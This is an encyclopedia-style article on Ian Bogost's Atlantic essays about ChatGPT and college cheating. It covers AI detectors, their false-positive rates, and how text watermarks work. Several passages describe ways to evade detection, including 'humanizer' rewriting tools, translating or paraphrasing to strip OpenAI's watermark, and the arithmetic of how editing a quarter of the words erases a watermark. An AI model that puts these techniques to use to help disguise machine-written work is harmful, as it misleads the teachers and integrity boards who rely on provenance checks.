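# Ian Bogost's Atlantic essays on AI, cheating and the university

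## Bogost and ChatGPT's first months on campus

Ian Bogost is an American scholar of media and computing, a video-game designer, a professor at Washington University in St. Louis (WashU) and a contributing writer at The Atlantic. In December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, he began writing there about how chatbots affect college coursework and the people who set, write and grade it. Three essays, from May 2023, August 2024 and August 2025, contain most of his reporting. A few shorter, earlier pieces show that he had a low opinion of the take-home essay before he had reported any cases of AI cheating.

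Much of the early attention to AI in higher education went to plagiarism and how colleges might police it, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *How AI Is Changing Higher Education* (2025).

### A professor who reports on professors

Bogost studied philosophy and comparative literature, worked in technology, advertising and Hollywood, and taught for almost 20 years at the Georgia Institute of Technology before he moved to WashU. He now has appointments there in film and media studies, computer science, and the school of art and design. He has written for The Atlantic since 2013. In *Persuasive Games* (2007), one of his eleven books, he holds that a game can make an argument through its rules. His best-known game, *Cow Clicker* (2010), mocked Facebook games by having players click on a picture of a cow every six hours. In a talk reported in *Focusing on “the Experience of Doing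 Things”* (Fetty, 2026), he said games attracted him as a place "where art and creativity and computation met". Someone with that interest could easily see a graded assignment as a set of rules with a reward, and wonder how people will play it.

Bogost also helps run the institution he writes about. He directed an academic programme at WashU in 2023 and is now an assistant vice provost in the university's central administration, working on its AI and design effort.

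Bogost's faculty position gives him material that an outside reporter would have trouble getting. Colleagues bring him their cases, such as the student paper marked "100% AI" that opens *The First Year of AI College Ends in Ruin* (Bogost, 2023). He also hears professors talk over lunch and receives the provost's emails.

Bogost's position also limits his evidence. Much of what he sees firsthand is at WashU, a private research university. He talks to people who are willing to talk, some of them anonymously, and does not survey anyone. In the May 2023 case, he asked a student for comment on AI after the student's own teachers had brought the suspect papers to him as director, which gave the student good reason to choose words carefully. Essays of this kind can show that a practice exists and how people explain it to themselves, but they are weak evidence of how common it is.

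### What a take-home essay measures

A take-home assignment is graded work that students do unsupervised. When it is an essay, the teacher sees only the finished text and infers that the student did the reading, weighed it and worked out an argument. Students could always cheat by borrowing or buying a paper, but they needed a friend or some money, and a copied paper left evidence.

A chatbot, a program that writes text in answer to a typed request, removes most of the cost of cheating and makes it harder to trace. Malik (2022) explains in *Mimic bullshitter and machine* that the large language model inside it picks up statistical regularities from huge amounts of human writing and uses them to predict which words should come next. The resulting essay is new, so a search for copied passages will usually find nothing.

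Some teachers thought at first that the format could still work. Robin (2023), who teaches political thought, writes in *How ChatGPT changed my plans for the fall* that he had reasoned that a student who could steer ChatGPT to a good paper, without an alert teacher noticing, must already know how to write one. An article by a Harvard undergraduate made him doubt this. He then had his daughter run a batch of his take-home questions through the program, and he changed his plans for the autumn.

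He feared losing the self-criticism that students learn by revising their own arguments. Underwood (2023), in *We can save what matters about writing at a price*, preferred the more hopeful answer of a task force on writing, which was to teach and discuss the process of writing as well as collect the product. But Underwood also acknowledged that a chatbot may learn to fake the reflection on process along with the essay.

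Colleges had two tools for policing the old assignment: plagiarism checkers and AI detectors. A plagiarism checker compares a paper with a database and can show the teacher the passage it matches. An AI detector is software that estimates how much of a text a machine wrote. It relies on the text alone, so it has no matching passage to show the teacher. It can also label human writing as machine-written, an error called a false positive, when the person writes predictably.

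University academic-integrity boards decide cases of suspected cheating under honour codes that predate chatbots. ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), a series on a history blog, treats the matter as simple: practically every code forbids unauthorised help, a chatbot that writes any part of an assignment is unauthorised help, and the penalty can range from failing the class to expulsion. A student in New Zealand had already reasoned that using a chatbot was allowed, because the university only prohibited getting *somebody* else to do the work and a program is not a person. ACOUP's reading is stronger where a code bans outside aid in general, but a board still has to establish what the student did.

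### Two Atlantic essays, a day apart

The New Zealand case comes from *The College Essay Is Dead* (Marche, 2022), which The Atlantic published on 6 December 2022. Stephen Marche, a novelist and former Shakespeare professor, opened with a paragraph on "learning styles" that Mike Sharples, a professor in the UK, had generated with GPT-3, an earlier model from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. Sharples considered the full essay graduate-level work. Marche invited readers to grade the paragraph and leaned towards a B+ himself, writing that it read like filler, "but so do most student essays". He also quoted Kevin Bryan of the University of Toronto, who had concluded within days of ChatGPT's release that teachers could no longer give take-home exams or homework.

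Marche's alarm was mostly about the humanities, whose departments judge undergraduates by essays and award doctorates for dissertations. Software could now write a good part of both. The humanities were already shrinking when it arrived. The number of English majors had nearly halved since the 1990s, and history enrolments had fallen 45 percent since 2007. Marche blamed humanists and engineers for ignoring each other for decades. He expected language models to force them together, since engineers would need ethics and history, and humanists would need to understand the machines.

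Marche predicted that students would take two years to figure out the technology, professors three more to notice, and administrators another five to decide what to do, if anything. His estimates for students and professors were far too long. WashU's provost emailed the whole faculty about ChatGPT at the start of the next semester, just weeks later. But the email asked professors to consider their response and didn't set a policy, and Marche's pessimism about administrators has proved more accurate.

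Bogost's own first essay, *ChatGPT Is Dumber Than You Think* (Bogost, 2022), came out on 7 December. Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* lists its subtitle, "Treat it like a toy, not a tool", in a round-up of early coverage. The essay began with a stiff warning that ChatGPT does not understand language and that its answers would lack depth. Bogost then revealed that ChatGPT had written the warning and remarked that this trick was already tired. A blogger who praised the essay in *ChatGPT Is a Smart Computer’s Impression of a Know-It-All* admitted to having worried, three paragraphs in, that Bogost had lost his edge.

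That reaction fits Bogost's argument that prose that startles people in a chat window looks terrible in a professional magazine, because what counts as convincing depends on the setting. He applied this to ordinary work, where a teacher may accept an essay because it exists and is competent, and a manager may accept a report because it came on time, without either finding much in it. On this view, a passable ChatGPT essay raises doubts about the standards of the reader who passed it.

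In a passage that Willison (2023) later reposted, Bogost called language models, which he considered poor at knowing things, "aesthetic instruments rather than epistemological ones". He compared them to a strange synthesizer on which a person can play text, trying out styles and meanings as a musician tries out sounds. He meant "toy" in this sense, and because he is a game designer, the word is less insulting than it may seem. In the 2026 talk he interpreted Alan Turing's imitation game, the test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, in a similar way. He thought the better question was whether a machine could be interesting and persuasive.

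The toy argument relied on how bad ChatGPT's prose was in December 2022, which weakened it, because a student who wants a passing grade does not need prose fit for a magazine. Bogost's point about readers who accept competent filler gets harder to dismiss as the filler improves.

Bogost criticized the assignment more harshly than ChatGPT. He called the take-home essay exam "a stupid format that everyone hates but nobody has the courage to kill". He approvingly cited John Warner, a writing teacher whose book *Why They Can't Write* attacks the five-paragraph essay, the standard school form with an introduction, three points and a conclusion. In Inframethodology's *How They Must Write*, another writing instructor took Bogost's remark personally and defended the form. The instructor argued that anyone who claims to know a subject should be able to write thirty coherent sentences about it. He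 added that a machine that can do this takes nothing away from an eighteen-year-old who can, just as a calculator takes nothing away from a child who has learned to add. He proposed putting students in a room for three hours without the internet and giving them a question they had not seen.

That would deal with the cheating problem while keeping the essay, and Bogost's jibe at take-home exams does not apply to it. The two disagree about whether conventional, orderly prose is an accomplishment worth testing at all.

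Shane Snyder, who taught at Georgia Tech, took Bogost's side against Marche's "grim future" in *With ChatGPT, We're Missing an Opportunity to Rethink Grading*. He gave ChatGPT one of his weekly discussion questions, got back a neat answer with no argument in it, and concluded that teachers could spot such work by eye, without a detector. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because Snyder knew ChatGPT had written the answer before he read it. His case against policing is stronger. He recalled reporting a student whose paper the plagiarism software Turnitin had scored at 75 percent similarity. The student had copied, but as far as Snyder could tell, left his office having learned nothing, and he never saw that student again. Snyder now asks students what grade they would give themselves and why, and thinks that less emphasis on grades would weaken the motive to cheat.

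### The work of telling who wrote what

By early 2023 OpenAI had offered its own detector, and Bogost raised a new complaint in his essay "ChatGPT Is About to Dump More Work on Everyone." *Labor Saving Technology That Creates More Work*, an Outside the Beltway post by James Joyner, a professor of security studies, quotes the essay at length. Bogost argued that the detector would make work even for teachers who wanted nothing to do with it. Someone would have to run papers through it, decide whether sending student work to OpenAI is ethical, write a procedure, and email it to everyone else, who would then have to read it and rework their lesson plans.

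Bogost called this hyperemployment, a term he had used almost a decade earlier. Computers let people take their jobs home, and they also shift specialists' tasks onto everyone, so office workers now do their own purchasing and accounting. He expected AI to follow the same pattern well outside education, with human-resources departments demanding reports on whether a person or a program had written a job posting. He concluded that AI might help people work, but that they would more likely end up working for it.

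Joyner thought the observation was sound but old, since word processors had already made professors and colonels do their own typing. He added that checking for AI earns a professor no credit, because annual appraisals cover teaching, research and service, and the work doesn't fit properly into any of them. One of his readers doubted that most businesses would care who wrote the monthly status report as long as it served its purpose. That is a fair objection to the wider forecast. It also shows why colleges had a worse problem, since a student essay, unlike a status report, is of little use except as evidence about the student.

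### The recommendation letter

Bogost turned to his own profession in *The End of Recommendation Letters*, published in The Atlantic on 20 April 2023. The essay begins in the faculty club in early spring, where professors at lunch are discussing AI, as usual by then. They ask one another whether their students are using it and how each is dealing with cheating. Then one of them wonders whether he could use it to write a reference letter for a student.

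Professors write many of these letters every year, for internships, jobs and graduate school. The letters are much alike but still take a long time to write. After the colleague raised the idea, others suggested that ChatGPT might also help with grant proposals or a syllabus. Bogost found the ideas revelatory and scandalous, because professors had spent the winter setting up task forces and adding warnings to their syllabi.

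Bogost then looked for academics who were already using ChatGPT in their work. A University of Texas professor, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal, used it as a starting point for lectures and letters. It seemed to halve the time a letter took. The professor conceded that the drafts were generic, but so was the average letter. Another anonymous professor, at American University, had ChatGPT write the "assessment criteria" that course and degree proposals must now contain. It produced just what an evaluator with no knowledge of the field would want to hear, and the text went into the actual proposal.

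Others used ChatGPT to get away from formula. Matt Huculak, who heads advanced research services at the University of Victoria's libraries, told Bogost that most professors keep old recommendation letters sorted by how good the student is, and adapt them. Huculak asked ChatGPT for an "excellent" letter and, with it open in one window, tried to write its opposite in another. He felt the result was the most human letter he had written in a long time. The student won a prestigious scholarship at Cambridge, though one case does not show that the method works. Stephanie Kane of George Mason University used ChatGPT to think through a new syllabus. It suggested readings that did not exist, so she took only topics and concepts from it. She liked that she could ask it questions she might have felt silly asking colleagues.

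Hank Blumenthal, a film producer who had been looking for academic jobs, asked ChatGPT to write a statement on diversity, equity and inclusion, a document that many of those jobs required. His own statement described the diverse crews and directors he had hired, but no school had taken him on, and he suspected that committees wanted something else. ChatGPT's lack of originality made it useful to him because he wanted to see what the expected statement sounded like.

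Bogost concluded that a professor's day is largely office work, and that AI can lighten it or at least let people feel superior to it. He thought students, overworked and worried about money, might be in the same position. They come to college first for the experience and second to learn and earn a credential, and they may see an obstacle where a teacher sees an unalloyed good. This was an old theme of his. In *Nobody Cares If Music Is Real Anymore*, on his website, Bogost lists among his favourites a pandemic-era piece summarised as "higher education was never about education".

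Professors and students both hand off writing that they find formulaic and do not much care about, but the writing serves different purposes. A reference letter informs a committee, which may lose little if a professor checks and signs a machine's draft. An essay assignment is meant to exercise the student, so even a good essay defeats that purpose if the student did not write it.

That September, Doctorow (2023) wrote that a professor had told him everyone in their department now produced recommendation letters by giving ChatGPT a few bullet points, then lightly editing and signing the result. Students had begun to ask for more letters, since each one took so little effort. Doctorow expected recipients to have a chatbot reduce the letters to bullet points again, with some of the information lost. The practice has since spread to medicine. AAMC's *AI will now draft your residency recommendation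 letter* describes a physician who gets an organised draft in about 30 seconds, asks for several revisions and edits the last one himself.

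## May 2023: the paper marked "100% AI"

In spring 2023 a professor in the academic programme Bogost directed showed him a student paper that an AI detector had marked "100% AI". A second professor then got the same score for a different paper by the same student. Both wanted to know what the score meant. Bogost did not know, and he opened *The First Year of AI College Ends in Ruin* by admitting that he still didn't.

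The second score adds less evidence than it seems to, because a student who writes predictably, or who runs every paper through the same software, may trigger the same detector error each time.

Bogost broke the problem into three questions. Can anyone know for certain that a student used AI? What does it mean to "use" AI on a paper? And when does use become cheating? The student told him he had run his text through a grammar checker and asked ChatGPT to improve certain lines. If that is true, he used AI, but the other two questions are still open. The student seemed to care more about efficiency than quality. "Sometimes I want to play basketball," he said. "Sometimes I want to work out." He also said AI eased his stress when little else had. Bogost does not report how the case ended.

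### What students and teachers told him

Over a few weeks Bogost talked with dozens of educators and students. He quoted eight of them, including the flagged student, and withheld the students' names so that they could be frank. The interviews show how many different things "using AI" already meant six months after ChatGPT's release, though they were not a representative survey.

A politics student at Pomona College had to write a research paper on colonialism in the Middle East. He gave ChatGPT his thesis and got the reply that it was bogus. He argued back and used some of the resulting counterarguments in his paper. Bogost thought this clever and entirely aboveboard, but pointed out that Turnitin's detector might still flag the student if he borrowed a bit too much of the chatbot's wording.

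A computer-science student at WashU, who was also a teaching assistant, knew that software could solve nearly every technical exercise in his courses. He saw some irony in the change from fully open-book assignments during the pandemic to a rule that allowed anything except AI. He felt that using a chatbot was "less morally bankrupt" than paying for Chegg, a tutoring service where students can buy answers. He was only comparing it with a worse kind of cheating, though Bogost added that a student who engages with a chatbot is at least doing some of the work.

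Matthew Boedy, an English professor at the University of North Georgia, had a student so disengaged that he sometimes came to class in pajamas. When the student handed in a surprisingly good essay, Boedy suspected a chatbot, and OpenAI's detector also flagged it. The student admitted that he hadn't known how to begin and had asked ChatGPT for an introduction and then for sources. With no firm policy to apply, Boedy discussed the material with him in person and graded him on the conversation. This worked without relying on the detector, because the student had confessed and Boedy could hear what he knew, but it took a private meeting for one paper.

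An English teacher in Florida loved his job in September but had decided by April to leave it and design software. Students had admitted using ChatGPT for assignments in an earlier term, one of them for every assignment, and he wondered why he was grading work they might not have read. Bogost presents AI as the last straw in a profession that funding cuts, gun violence and state interference had already worn down, so the case is poor evidence of what chatbots do on their own.

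Other professors worried about which students would lose most. Dennis Jerz of Seton Hill University thought AI was most tempting to students who weren't invested in a class and only needed to produce passable work quickly. Julian Hanna of Tilburg University expected that the best students would either not need AI or be afraid of getting caught, while weaker students would learn less than before.

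Athena Aktipis, a psychologist at Arizona State University, had rebuilt her class around discussions and projects that students defined themselves, with less homework. She told Bogost that her students said it made them feel human in a way other classes didn't. That is encouraging, but it is her own report and doesn't show whether they learned more.

### What the score and the "98 percent" meant

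The detector in Bogost's programme came from Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker was already part of the software WashU students use to hand in work. Turnitin added AI detection in April 2023. Bogost wrote that teachers could not opt out, although EdWeek Market Brief's *Turnitin Latest Company to Debut AI-Writing Detection Tool* (2023) mentions exceptions for a few customers.

The figure in "100% AI" is the share of a paper's sentences that Turnitin's model labels as AI. According to Turnitin's current guide, the model gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, taking the surrounding text into account, and labels the sentence as AI if the score passes a threshold. The percentage therefore estimates how much of a paper a machine wrote, not the probability that a machine wrote it. In papers of only a few hundred words, the result tends to be all or nothing, so a mixture of human and AI text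 can be marked as entirely AI. A student who had ChatGPT polish some lines of a short paper could get 100 percent that way.

The "98 percent certainty" is a separate number. Annie Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, told EdWeek Market Brief that the company flagged text only when it was 98 percent sure, based on data from its own lab, to keep false positives below 1 percent. The figure describes how cautiously Turnitin set its threshold, not the share of flagged students who had cheated. For *Testing Turnitin's New AI Detector*, Drozdowski interviewed an instructional technologist at Johns Hopkins who had worked with the tool and still misread the figure as a 1-in-50 chance that a flagged text was written by a human.

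Turnitin also declined to draw conclusions about misconduct. A spokesperson told Bogost that the score should only help a teacher decide whether to review the paper further or talk to the student. She conceded that grammar checkers and translation software could cause false positives and that "some people simply write very predictably". Chechitelli's *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities* advised teachers to plan for such errors and give students the benefit of the doubt. The advice is sensible, but teachers still face all three of Bogost's questions and have an extra procedure to follow, much as he had predicted when OpenAI released its detector.

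Teachers ran 38 million papers through Turnitin's AI detector in its first six weeks, and many found the results confusing, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). That spring Turnitin responded to complaints about false positives by replacing scores under 20 percent with an asterisk and raising the minimum length from 150 to 300 words. Schwartz and Riley, at the University of Denver, noticed that the company's claim of under 1 percent false positives now covered only documents with at least 20 percent AI writing. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that the company gave a false positive rate of 4 percent for single sentences.

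### How often a flag is wrong

A detector with a low false-positive rate can still lead to many false accusations if students wrote most of the papers themselves. Suppose that students hand in 1,000 papers and that chatbots wrote 100 of them. The detector catches 85 of those, which matches Chechitelli's estimate to Drozdowski that Turnitin found about 85 percent of AI writing. Suppose it also flags 2 percent of the other 900 papers, twice the maximum rate Turnitin claimed, which adds 18 flags. If teachers turn every flag into an accusation, 18 of their 103 accusations are false, or about 17 percent.

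In general, if *p* is the share of papers that chatbots wrote, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false-positive rate, then:

share of flags that are false = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*]

If the false-positive rate in the example were 1 percent, 9 of 94 flags would be wrong, or about 10 percent. If the rate stayed at 2 percent but chatbots wrote half the papers, only 10 of 435 flags would be wrong. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives an example in which only 1 percent of essays come from AI. Its imaginary detector is right about 95 percent of AI essays and 95 percent of human ones, but just 16 percent of its flags are correct.

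A teacher with one flagged paper doesn't know *p* for that class, let alone for that student. Boedy had a reason to suspect the paper before he ran any software, so his flag was more likely to be correct than one from a routine scan of everybody's work.

Schnell also explains why no detector can be perfect as long as a person and a chatbot could produce the same text. If half the essays come from each source, the lowest possible average error is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of writing are, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when no text could come from both. Only tests can show how much they overlap in practice.

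### From the first detectors to the current ones

Early tests supported Bogost's doubts. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that the detector Boedy used caught only 26 percent of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human ones. OpenAI tested it on a deliberately difficult set of texts, but at those rates it would flag 26 of the 1,000 papers above correctly and 81 wrongly. OpenAI withdrew the tool because of its low accuracy on 20 July 2023, two months after Bogost's essay.

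Bogost had also worried that students with English as a second language would rely more on grammar checkers and chatbots, and so be flagged more often. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) found that such writers could be flagged even without using AI. The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors labelled 61 percent of these essays as AI-generated, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that all seven got wrong had especially low perplexity, meaning that a language model could easily predict their wording. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, the false-positive rate dropped to about 12 percent.

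Those results concern the software of early 2023. The best commercial detectors now wrongly flag far less human writing. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three of them on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on AI versions of the same material. Pangram made almost no errors in either direction and was the only one that could keep false positives to 0.5 percent without missing much AI text. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, found that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19. All three caught nearly all the text that chatbots wrote from a short, plain prompt.

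The most relevant test for students used admissions essays. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.8 percent of those who applied before ChatGPT existed, and Pangram for 0.3 percent. The researchers found no higher rate for international applicants or for those who had taken English tests. If a detector flagged 0.3 percent of the 900 honest papers in the example, it would produce about three false accusations alongside the 85 correct ones.

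In the same study, five admissions officers told AI essays from human ones better than chance but much less accurately than commercial detectors. That counts against Snyder's confidence that teachers can spot a chatbot's work by eye.

Not every detector has improved. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available, non-commercial detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. The false-positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent on the same documents. Turnitin, the product in Bogost's story, is harder to judge because the company declined to let Bloomberg test it. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports that Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University ran 81 sample essays through Turnitin, which flagged none of the wholly human ones. But its estimates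 of the percentage of AI text were often too high where students might have used a little AI, and consistently too low where a chatbot had written most or all of the text.

Detectors have had more trouble with Bogost's second question, what counts as using AI. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a chatbot improve the prose of human-written research abstracts. Pangram and GPTZero had flagged none of the originals from 2013 to 2015, but they flagged 38 to 80 percent of the polished versions, depending on the detector and the age of the abstract. These flags aren't simply mistakes, because the chatbot did more than correct grammar. But they show that a student who had ChatGPT improve his own writing can look to a detector much like one who had it write the paper. So Bogost's worry about second-language students still applies to those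 who use AI to polish their English, even if a good detector no longer mistakes their unaided writing for a machine's.

Determined cheats can also evade the software. When Karr and colleagues put AI text through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites it to escape detection, the two detectors caught less than 4 percent of it. Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram resistant to a different humanizer a year earlier, so the result depends on both the humanizer and the detector. New chatbots can also make detection less reliable. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) found that Pangram wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but missed 6.5 percent of the rewrites by one model and 80 percent of those by another.

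Bogost wrote in 2023 that identifying cheaters was "more or less impossible". That claim is now too strong for students who paste in a chatbot's answer unchanged at a university with one of the better detectors. It still holds fairly well for those who edit or disguise the text, and a teacher can't tell from any score whether a student's use of AI broke a rule.

### Software, policy and tired teachers

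Bogost expected the arms race to continue. Professors could accept some kinds of AI work and forbid others, he wrote, but the software their universities gave them would shape those choices, and technology would prove stronger than "official policy or deep reflection". For example, by replacing scores below 20 percent with an asterisk, Turnitin decided for teachers at thousands of institutions how much suspected AI writing was worth their attention. But universities could turn the detector off. Vanderbilt did so in 2023 over doubts about its accuracy, and Turnitin's current guide tells administrators how.

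He expected modest updates to honour codes and thought academic-integrity boards would have to interpret evidence from AI detectors. By the time each new system was in place, the technology and the customs around it might have changed again.

Bogost conceded that teachers might need to change what students do and how it is graded, as they had when classes moved online. But he thought such a redesign would exhaust faculty and students, who would all have to try to keep up and would fail. Aktipis's class was his one example of a redesign that had gone well, and he did not say how much work it had taken. He hoped that teachers would still find some room to teach, but in May 2023 he had no proposal for giving them the time.

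## August 2024: integrity boards without proof and colleges without a plan

On 19 August 2024, as colleges prepared for their third academic year with ChatGPT, Bogost published *AI Cheating Is Getting Worse*. He had talked to Kyle Jensen, who directs writing programmes at Arizona State University that teach 23,000 students a year. Marche had declared the college essay dead within a week of ChatGPT's release, and Jensen wanted to move on from mourning it.

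Some remedies from 2023 are impractical at Jensen's scale. Boedy had settled a suspicious case by discussing the material with the student and grading the conversation. If Jensen's teachers suspected one student in twenty, once a year, and each talk took half an hour, they would need 1,150 meetings and 575 hours.

Bogost thought the dismay of the first year had turned into "absurdism". Teachers kept teaching while they wondered whether they were grading students or computers. The Florida teacher had wondered much the same about his own marking in 2023, and Bogost now described it as a general condition of teaching. Even a minority of cheats can create this doubt, because a teacher who can't tell which five of thirty papers came from a chatbot has reason to doubt them all.

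### Why the boards got stuck

In *What If AI Isn't Cheating?*, the historian Claire Potter quotes Bogost's account of how colleges got into this position: "Academic-integrity boards realized they couldn't fairly adjudicate uncertain cases." Some students whom colleges labelled as cheats had used AI for legitimate reasons or had only run a grammar checker. Faculty then asked students not to use AI, or at least to say when they did, but Bogost wrote that this wasn't enough.

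Potter dates these events to the end of 2024 and doesn't name the essay. The passage isn't in Bogost's May 2023 essay, and Public Seminar, which republished Potter's piece, dates the original to 22 July 2025, before Bogost's August 2025 essay came out. The passage therefore almost certainly comes from the August 2024 essay, which was published too early to describe the end of that year.

An integrity board has to decide whether a particular student cheated, but in a suspected chatbot case its only evidence may be a detector's score and the student's explanation that they used a grammar checker. Convicting on scores alone will punish some honest students, but a board that requires better evidence will mostly catch those who confess.

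Asking students to abstain from AI or disclose their use of it did not solve this problem, because teachers still lacked the proof they needed to show that a student had broken the rule. Disclosure rules also give students a reason to hide their AI use, since admitting it invites questions and they can often get away with saying nothing. In an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025), students were unsure what counted as cheating and wary of admitting they had used AI.

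Some students may not notice when they have something to declare. Potter quotes Meghan O'Rourke, who edits The Yale Review and teaches writing at Yale, on how this happens. A student asks a chatbot to summarise an unread PDF, then to help outline an essay on Nietzsche. The chatbot offers to fill in passages or draft the opening paragraphs, and from then on the student has to "actively resist the offer of help".

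Potter puts much of the blame on the assignments. Teachers specify a page length, a citation style and a grading rubric, she argues, and then object when students treat writing as a product. Without that attitude, "we wouldn't believe that there was a fake version of the product." Her argument resembles the contempt Bogost expressed for the take-home essay in 2022, and it helps explain why students cheat. It is less useful to an integrity board, because a college that grants degrees still has to know whose work it is grading.

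Lack of proof isn't always the obstacle. In Daily Nous' *The Integrity of Academic Integrity Enforcement* (2025), an integrity officer at a public liberal-arts college describes two students who, several teachers had found, were systematically generating papers with AI against explicit rules. The college's policy allowed charges for past semesters, but the administration would not act, and the officer saw some reason to suspect political motives. This is one side's account of one college, but if it is accurate, better detection would not have helped.

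### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that an AI company can add to its model's text to identify that text later. In principle, it gives an integrity board stronger evidence than a detector's guess from style, because the company added the pattern itself.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains how the company watermarks text from its chatbot, Claude. A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would do equally well. After "The weather today was cold and", it might choose "overcast" or "grey", and a random number normally decides which. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words decide instead. The choices look just as random to a reader, but anyone who has the key can check whether a text matches these choices more often than chance would explain.

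A simpler scheme, the green list, makes the arithmetic easy to see. Before each choice, the key and the preceding words split the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, and the model leans towards green. A human writer, who doesn't know the key, will pick green about half the time. If a passage has *n* tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model works in) and *g* of them are green, the detector calculates

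*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / (½√*n*)

In a passage of 200 tokens, 130 green ones give a *z* of about 4.2. Fewer than 1 in 50,000 human passages would score that high by chance. Anthropic's method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, is subtler because it doesn't favour any set of words overall, but it also relies on the combined effect of many small choices. It therefore works badly on short texts, and on facts and code, where often only one word is right.

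### From OpenAI's unreleased tool to the EU's rules

About two weeks before Bogost's essay, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a watermarking tool to catch students cheating with ChatGPT but had not released it. Willison (2024) found the story more complicated than its headline and noted that OpenAI had apparently had working prototypes for a couple of years. In a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one.

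The Decoder (2024) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the watermark and given its reasons for caution. The pattern survived paraphrasing but not translation, rewriting with another company's model, or having ChatGPT insert special characters between words and then deleting them. OpenAI called getting around it "trivial". It also worried about non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing, and about how many false positives even a low error rate would produce across a huge volume of text. Watermarking also posed a commercial problem, since cheats would have a reason to switch to a competitor if only OpenAI marked its text.

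European law has since reduced that problem. Since 2 August 2026 the EU AI Act has required companies that serve the European market to mark AI-generated text, with a transition period for older models. Anthropic announced its watermark that month and said it would mark text worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the watermark by region. OpenAI published *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) in October. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that developers could switch the watermark on immediately and that OpenAI would mark ChatGPT's text in the EU within weeks. That plan does not cover ChatGPT users on an American campus such as Bogost's.

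OpenAI's test caught about 80 percent of 200-token passages when it allowed 1 percent false positives, but only 17 percent after someone changed a quarter of the words. The green-list example shows why light editing can weaken the watermark so much. Suppose the key uses the previous four tokens. A token then keeps its signal only if it and the four before it are all unchanged. If a student replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, the chance of that is 0.75⁵, or about 24 percent. The 30 surplus green tokens shrink to about 7, and *z* falls to 1, a value that roughly one human passage in six would reach. OpenAI's scheme may differ, but any watermark that depends on the preceding words has this weakness.

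Teachers also need access to the watermark detector. Anthropic promised a detection service for developers in August, and OpenAI is starting with researchers. Stellman (2026) reported in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that in November most people still had no way to check a text for Claude's watermark. The companies have reason to be careful about access, because a student with a detector could keep editing until the watermark disappeared.

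After a positive result, a board still has to decide whether the student cheated. Anthropic says its watermark can show that Claude was probably involved, but not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A student who has Claude correct only grammar and punctuation will usually leave too few marked words to detect, which would protect some of the people whom boards had wrongly accused. But a student who writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it will hand in a fully marked text, because Claude chose every English word. Whether that is cheating depends on the course's rules.

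John Naughton, a technology columnist, replied to Bogost's essay that no technical fix was coming, but that teaching writing as a process could work. He now looks slightly too pessimistic about technical fixes, since watermarks can catch a student who pastes in a long answer unchanged. Process-based assessment takes more of teachers' time, because they grade drafts and discussion as well as the finished text, and Underwood had already warned that a chatbot might learn to fake the process. *Awareness of the AI cheating crisis grows* also favours putting process above product, but points out that most colleges lack the money to support their staff through such a large change, especially a quick one.

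### Was cheating getting worse?

Eleven days after Bogost's essay, Jay Caspian Kang took nearly the opposite view in The New Yorker. His main evidence appears in RealClearBooks' excerpt, *Does A.I. Really Encourage Cheating in Schools?* (2024). Turnitin had reviewed more than 200 million papers and found that AI had written about 3 percent more or less entirely, and that about 10 percent contained some AI text. Kang distrusted a company's data about its own product but thought these numbers did not suggest an epidemic. He also cited research in which up to 70 percent of students admitted to cheating at least once in the past month, about the same as before chatbots.

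Kang was less interested in policing than in what AI revealed about teaching. In *Of Note*, a schoolteacher's summary, Gold (2024) writes that Kang placed AI among earlier classroom worries such as graphing calculators and Wikipedia.

Turnitin's 3 percent is a share of papers, and the share of students behind it could be much larger. If each student hands in ten papers a year, 3 percent of papers could come from 3 percent of students who cheat on every paper, or from 30 percent who each cheat once. The figure also leaves out AI text that the detector missed and includes AI text that a teacher had allowed. A single year's figure can't show whether cheating is rising.

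The surveys compare different years, but they count people who cheated at least once. A student who used to copy one homework answer a month and now has ChatGPT write every essay would count as a cheater in both surveys, so the rate would stay the same while the amount of cheating went up. The surveys also rely on students recognising what they did as cheating. A professor writing for Fortune (2026) explains that some don't, and that others excuse themselves because everyone does it or because their teachers are bad at the job. Sociologists call these excuses "techniques of neutralization". The professor also cites a 2020 study in which 32 percent of 840 undergraduates had cheated in some way on an exam. Cheating was therefore common before ChatGPT, but the 32 percent can't be compared with Kang's 70 percent, which covers a different kind of cheating over a different period.

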